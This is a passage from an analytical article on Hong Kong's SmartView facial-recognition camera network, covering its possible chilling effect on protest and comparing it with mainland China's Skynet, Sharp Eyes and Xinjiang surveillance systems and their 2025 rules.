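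Tang's point about other channels could also be partly right. Some residents may prefer to write to an official, and some lost interest in protest after the violence of 2019. A fall in the number of marches does not show whether people stayed away for these reasons or out of fear.

### Separating the cameras from the laws

Several things discouraged protest in Hong Kong before facial recognition arrived. Pandemic rules limited gatherings from 2020 to 2022, the group behind the largest marches disbanded in 2021, and both national security laws were in force before SmartView began. Because these events came so close together, no one could measure the cameras' effect from protest numbers alone.

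The effects of these causes also multiply. A marcher's risk of punishment is roughly the chance that police identify her times the chance that they then punish her. Facial recognition raises the first chance, and harsher laws raise the second. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Chance of punishment once identified | Overall risk if police identify 2% of marchers | Overall risk if police identify 40% of marchers |
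|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (mild laws) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5% (harsh laws) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |

With the same cameras, better identification adds about four punishments per 10,000 marchers under the mild laws and 190 under the harsh ones. Because the cameras' effect depends on the laws, it makes little sense to divide people's fear into a share from the cameras and a share from the laws, but researchers can ask how much facial recognition adds under the present laws. This also explains why the same software might frighten few people in a city where police almost never punish peaceful protest.

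Researchers could try to measure any chilling effect from the cameras because police install them on some streets before others, while the national security laws apply across the whole city. They could compare attendance at similar events, such as union street stalls or charity rallies, in places that had just received cameras and places that did not yet have them. If attendance fell only where cameras had been installed, the laws alone would not explain it. But police chose busy areas and crime black spots first, so researchers would have to match the streets carefully. They might also find too few public events to compare.

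Surveys could reach people who never attend gatherings, but Hong Kongers may not tell a telephone interviewer that they fear the police. A list experiment reduces this problem. Researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a fifth: "I stayed away from a lawful gathering because of cameras." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent of people probably stayed away, and no individual has had to admit it. The method requires a large sample and an organisation willing to run the survey. The Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute, the city's best-known independent pollster, suspended its self-funded surveys in February 2025 after national security police had questioned its chief executive.

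Police hold the most useful records. Without identifying anyone, they could publish how many approved searches covered footage of public gatherings, what offence each concerned and how many led to a charge. They could also publish how many protest notifications they receive each year, how many of these organisers withdraw and what conditions are attached to the rest. If the searches were few and confined to violent offences, the nurse would have a better reason to march than Chow's assurance.

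## The comparison with mainland Chinese surveillance

The study of unrest in mainland localities is relevant to SmartView only if Hong Kong and the mainland use facial recognition in similar ways. People who compare them may mean that Hong Kong has similar technology, that it uses it for similar political ends, or that its cameras feed into the mainland's network. Each of these could be true without the others.

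AFP itself made the comparison with mainland China on 3 October 2025, the day Tang discussed the plan with lawmakers. In the version NDTV published, it wrote that the cameras were bringing the city "closer to China", where authorities often monitor public spaces with cutting-edge technology. Later that month, Biometric Update wrote that Hong Kong was "following in the footsteps of Mainland China". AFP's French report of 16 November 2026 did not make the comparison explicitly.

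Samantha Hoffman and Steve Tsang came closer to comparing political goals when they spoke to CNN in October 2024. The claim that the networks are connected comes from a June 2025 Biometric Update article. None of these remarks was a reaction to the activation.

### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Xinjiang platform

*Designing Alternatives to China's Surveillance State*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several overlapping surveillance programmes on the mainland, including Skynet (天网工程) and Sharp Eyes (雪亮工程). Skynet put cameras in cities under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Sharp Eyes began in 2015 and aimed to extend coverage to the countryside and combine rural and urban systems, according to *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, an investigation of government procurement notices by ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society. Nine state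 and Communist Party bodies issued the founding document for Sharp Eyes.

The planners wanted cameras in all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020, partly for political reasons. ChinaFile found many official documents and media reports warning that people with different grievances could "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". The documents treated "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots, as something to predict and prevent alongside violent crime.

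Sharp Eyes also enlisted residents. CSET's *Sharp Eyes Surveillance Program Expands Dramatically* quotes the researchers Joshua Rudolph and Dahlia Peterson, who described it as a mixture of advanced technology and Mao-era neighbourhood informing. In some villages, people could watch local cameras on their televisions and alert the authorities. Hong Kong police have announced nothing similar for SmartView.

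The harshest mainland example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the code of a phone app that officers used with the platform. The platform gathered information from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It prompted officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or seldom talking to neighbours. Human Rights Watch found that officials sent some of the people the platform flagged to detention camps.

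Police say SmartView's facial recognition searches for people they already want to find, whereas the Xinjiang platform could flag people as suspects because of their habits. This difference is larger than any difference in camera accuracy, and it is a good reason not to equate the system police switched on in November 2026 with the one in Xinjiang.

SmartView has AI functions besides facial recognition. In a March 2026 Legislative Council paper, the Security Bureau and police wrote that video analysis at large events would help officers "detect high-risk behaviour", but they did not define the phrase. It could mean people climbing a barrier or pushing towards a crowded exit, which software should report quickly. If it included unfurling a banner, SmartView would be closer to the mainland's attempts to anticipate unrest.

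### What the mainland's 2025 rules leave to the police

The mainland now has published rules for both cameras and facial recognition. The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) took effect on 1 April of that year. They ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms, require conspicuous signs, and make operators log who retrieves footage and why. The State Council announced them as a way to protect privacy while safeguarding public security.

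Mainland rules place many of the duties on the organisations that run cameras. Shopping centres, schools and hospitals must build systems to official standards, and government departments guide where the cameras go. Operators have 30 days after switching on a system to give the local police its location, the number and type of cameras, and how long it stores footage. Police can fine those who fail to register. Hong Kong malls, by contrast, can choose whether to join SmartView.

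The regulations let state bodies view and retrieve footage when their legal duties require it, under powers and procedures in other laws. Officers must not take more than they need. But the regulations do not themselves require a judge's approval, and they leave supervision of police to the force's internal system. A higher police body or another responsible department corrects abuses. The public may report an officer, but the regulations create no independent body to hear complaints.

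The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, which took effect on 1 June 2025. The measures require anyone processing faces to have a specific purpose and sufficient need, choose the least harmful method and assess the effects beforehand. A business generally cannot make facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Organisations that store the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the regulator.

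These rules could help someone whose gym demands a face scan. Before they existed, Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park over its facial recognition gates and won an order to delete his facial data. The rules offer much less protection against police. Equipment in public places must be "necessary to maintain public security", and maintaining public security is the police's job. Several other protections, including notification and limits on sending faces over the internet, do not apply when another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The police are also among the authorities that enforce the rules.

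A Hong Konger cannot rely on either set of rules. The measures' translators note that "within the PRC" refers to the mainland and excludes Hong Kong. Hong Kong's own privacy ordinance binds the police, but the detailed procedures for SmartView are internal. The mainland has therefore done more than the Hong Kong police to publish rules for facial recognition. However, publication has not given mainlanders an outside check on police searches, so publishing rules in Hong Kong would not be enough on its own to provide one.

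### The systems side by side

The table compares SmartView with mainland public camera systems in general. Practice varies between mainland provinces, and Xinjiang is an extreme case.

| Feature | SmartView | Mainland systems |
|---|---|---|
| Camera density | About 10 per square kilometre at the end of 2025; about 54 planned for 2028 | No official national count; outside estimates run to hundreds of millions of cameras, including private ones |
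| Links to private cameras | Voluntary; four malls have reportedly agreed | Malls and other venues must install cameras to official standards and register them; police can retrieve footage |
| Identity databases searched | **Unknown.** Police have described entering a suspect's features or a family's photograph | Rules encourage use of the national population database to identify people |
| Stated purposes | National security, crime prevention and detection, public order | Public security, including the prevention of "mass incidents" |
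| Approval | Police inspector or above, for each use | Powers set by other laws; the 2025 rules add no judge |
| Data sharing | Links Hong Kong departments and public bodies; **any sharing with mainland agencies is unknown** | Sharp Eyes aims to combine systems across places and agencies |
| Legal remedies | Privacy Commissioner, judicial review and compensation claims, with exemptions for crime and security | Complaints to regulators or police; citizens can sue officials, but courts answer to the Party |
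| Supplier | **Unknown** | Mostly Chinese companies |

Hong Kong's density figures are its camera totals divided by its area. An older leaflet, the Hong Kong Police Force's *Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Televisions (“CCTVs”) Installation Scheme*, gives a density of 1.8 per square kilometre for the first 2,000 cameras. It compares this with 30.4 for the United Kingdom, 53.1 for Macao and 128.6 for Singapore, but gives no figure for the mainland.

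On that scale, Hong Kong in 2028 would be level with Macao and well below Singapore. But the leaflet made Hong Kong look much less watched than it was, because its Hong Kong figure counted only the police scheme, while the British total of 7.3 million almost certainly included shops' and homeowners' cameras. Biometric Update, citing the research firm Comparitech, reported that Hong Kong had more than 54,500 public cameras in mid-2025, about seven for every 1,000 people.

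The database SmartView searches matters more than camera density, because it determines whose faces police can identify. Hong Kong's Immigration Department holds a photograph of nearly every resident aged 11 or over for the identity card system. If SmartView could search those photographs, police could identify almost any clear face. If it could search only custody photographs, most residents would not be in the database. Police have not said which is closer to the truth.

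The supplier is also undisclosed. Officials planned to award the contract for the next two phases in April 2026 and gave geopolitical reasons for avoiding an open tender. Police gave closely matching reasons for a different computer system, which they bought directly after cancelling a tender, the South China Morning Post reported. The wording therefore looks like a stock justification and is of little help in identifying who won this contract.

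The supplier could plausibly be a mainland company, because the United States has sanctioned Hong Kong security officials, including Tang, and Western firms may be wary of selling to the police. In February 2026 Tang told lawmakers that geopolitics must not affect the supply of equipment, RTHK reported. Using a mainland supplier would raise questions about who maintains the software and who can access the data, but it would not prove a link to mainland police. British public bodies, for example, bought cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision for years without connecting them to Skynet, the mainland's video surveillance network.

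### Chow's reply that many places do it

On 14 February 2026, nine months before the activation, Chow answered the suggestion that Hong Kong is unusual by describing AI in camera networks as a trend that other developed cities were also exploring, according to RTHK's *More CCTV 'puts police streets ahead in crime fight'* (2026). The next day, he said that many places already used facial recognition and that people could see cameras every few steps in many places, "not just on the mainland", RTHK reported.

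London's police also use facial recognition, and a camera that finds a robber works in much the same way under any government. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the technology itself as a mark of mainland rule. It also weakens AFP's phrase about moving closer to China, since Hong Kong was also moving closer to police practice in parts of Britain.

But Chow's examples mix up having cameras with using them to match faces. Cameras every few steps are common in rich cities, though police less often match faces on them, and European law allows this in real time only in narrow cases. The Hong Kong Police Force blurs the same distinction on its website, which lists Britain, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Japan, the mainland and Macao as places where police have used public cameras effectively. The list supports installing cameras, but it does not show that police in all seven places search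 them for faces, or under what rules.

The list also makes it harder for officials to dismiss the comparison as a foreign smear, because they use the mainland as a model themselves. Their point is that its cameras help police catch criminals. Hoffman and Tsang were worried about what else police might do with the cameras, and the popularity of cameras elsewhere does not address that concern.

### How far the purposes are alike

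The older leaflet lists three purposes for Hong Kong's cameras: deterring street crime, helping detectives and keeping public order. It does not mention national security. The force's current SmartView page adds "Safeguarding National Security" above the same three. The leaflet uses figures for the first phase in 2024, and police were citing national security as a reason for the programme by October 2025, so they seem to have changed the official purposes between those dates.

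This is some of the best evidence for the claim about political ends, because it comes from the police and shows that the programme's stated scope grew after it began. Two days after the activation, police again listed national security among the network's purposes in a statement to Global Times, Zhao reported.

The official who added the national security wording to the web page may have been following a general instruction, with no plan for the cameras in mind. Hong Kong departments have added such wording to many kinds of documents in recent years, including restaurant licences in 2025. The change still has a practical effect, because officers have to fit a SmartView search to one of the official purposes, and the new line gives them a purpose that the leaflet did not contain.

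The successes police have publicised involve burglary, robbery and missing people, not peaceful critics. This is weak evidence in the force's favour, because police choose which cases to publicise and the function was new. Mainland planners wrote openly that they wanted to prevent illegal assembly. Hong Kong officials have not said that about SmartView, although the aims of crowd control and national security could together cover it.

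The current evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that Hong Kong police could use facial recognition politically. They have the legal means and an official purpose broad enough to allow it, and the mainland shows how authorities can use cameras this way. Nobody outside the force has the records to establish whether Hong Kong police do so.

### Was Hong Kong joining Beijing's Sharp Eyes?

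In June 2025 Biometric Update reported that Hong Kong police were connecting the city's cameras to "Beijing's Sharp Eyes project", but said it was unclear how Sharp Eyes worked in Hong Kong. If true, this would be the most serious form of the comparison, because mainland authorities might be able to see Hong Kong's streets directly.

The most likely explanation is a mistranslation. SmartView's Chinese name, 銳眼, literally means "sharp eyes". The mainland project's name, 雪亮工程, means something like "Snow-Bright Project" and contains neither "sharp" nor "eye". It alludes to Mao's saying that the eyes of the masses are as bright as snow, and English writers translate it freely as "Sharp Eyes". Biometric Update was drawing on Chinese-language reports from HK01 and Sing Tao, and a literal translation of 銳眼, whether by a person or software, would match the mainland project's English name.

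The details in the article fit SmartView closely:

- Police had installed 615 sets of cameras in 2024 and planned 1,385 more in 2025. These add up to exactly 2,000, the number Raymond Siu had promised for Hong Kong's own programme.
- "Sharp Eyes" had helped detect 292 cases and arrest 512 people by April 2025. Police credited SmartView with more than 400 cases and 787 arrests by that October, which is about where the count should have been.
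- An officer of the rank of inspector or above had to authorise access, as under SmartView.
- The cameras to be connected belonged to the metro operator and to Hong Kong's transport, leisure and housing departments. SmartView connects the same kinds of cameras.

The article's account of the Hong Kong system is consistent with a single network. Its description of Beijing's project, including the 2016 five-year plan and the companies that helped profile Uyghurs, seems to be background the writer looked up under the English name. In October 2025, Biometric Update repeated the claim in an article that also discussed SmartView by name, as if police were running one programme and joining another.

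The police force may have chosen the name because it echoed the mainland one, or because it suggested good eyesight. In either case, a shared English translation does not show that the two networks are connected. The June 2025 article and later accounts that rely on it should not be treated as evidence of a connection.

### Sharing without a shared network

Even if that article is wrong, Hong Kong could still share SmartView data with the mainland. An officer could send mainland colleagues a photograph and a list of sightings without any link between the cameras. The 2020 national security law provides a channel for similar sharing. Article 53 requires Beijing's security office in Hong Kong to set up working arrangements with the city's own national security authorities, including for sharing information. Under Article 55, the office can also take over certain serious cases, which mainland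 prosecutors and courts then handle.

In October 2022, 27 years after lawmakers passed Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, its section restricting transfers of personal data out of the city was still not in force. The ordinance's limits on new uses of data do apply, with exemptions for crime and security. Hong Kong and mainland police also have legitimate reasons to cooperate, such as when a kidnapper flees across the boundary, so evidence of some sharing would not by itself prove political use.

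The funding paper lists cameras at boundary control points among those SmartView will connect, but does not mention sharing data with the mainland. When lawmakers discussed the system's privacy in February 2026, Tang promised encryption and controlled access. Those measures can keep out hackers and unauthorised officers, but would not stop an authorised one from passing on search results.
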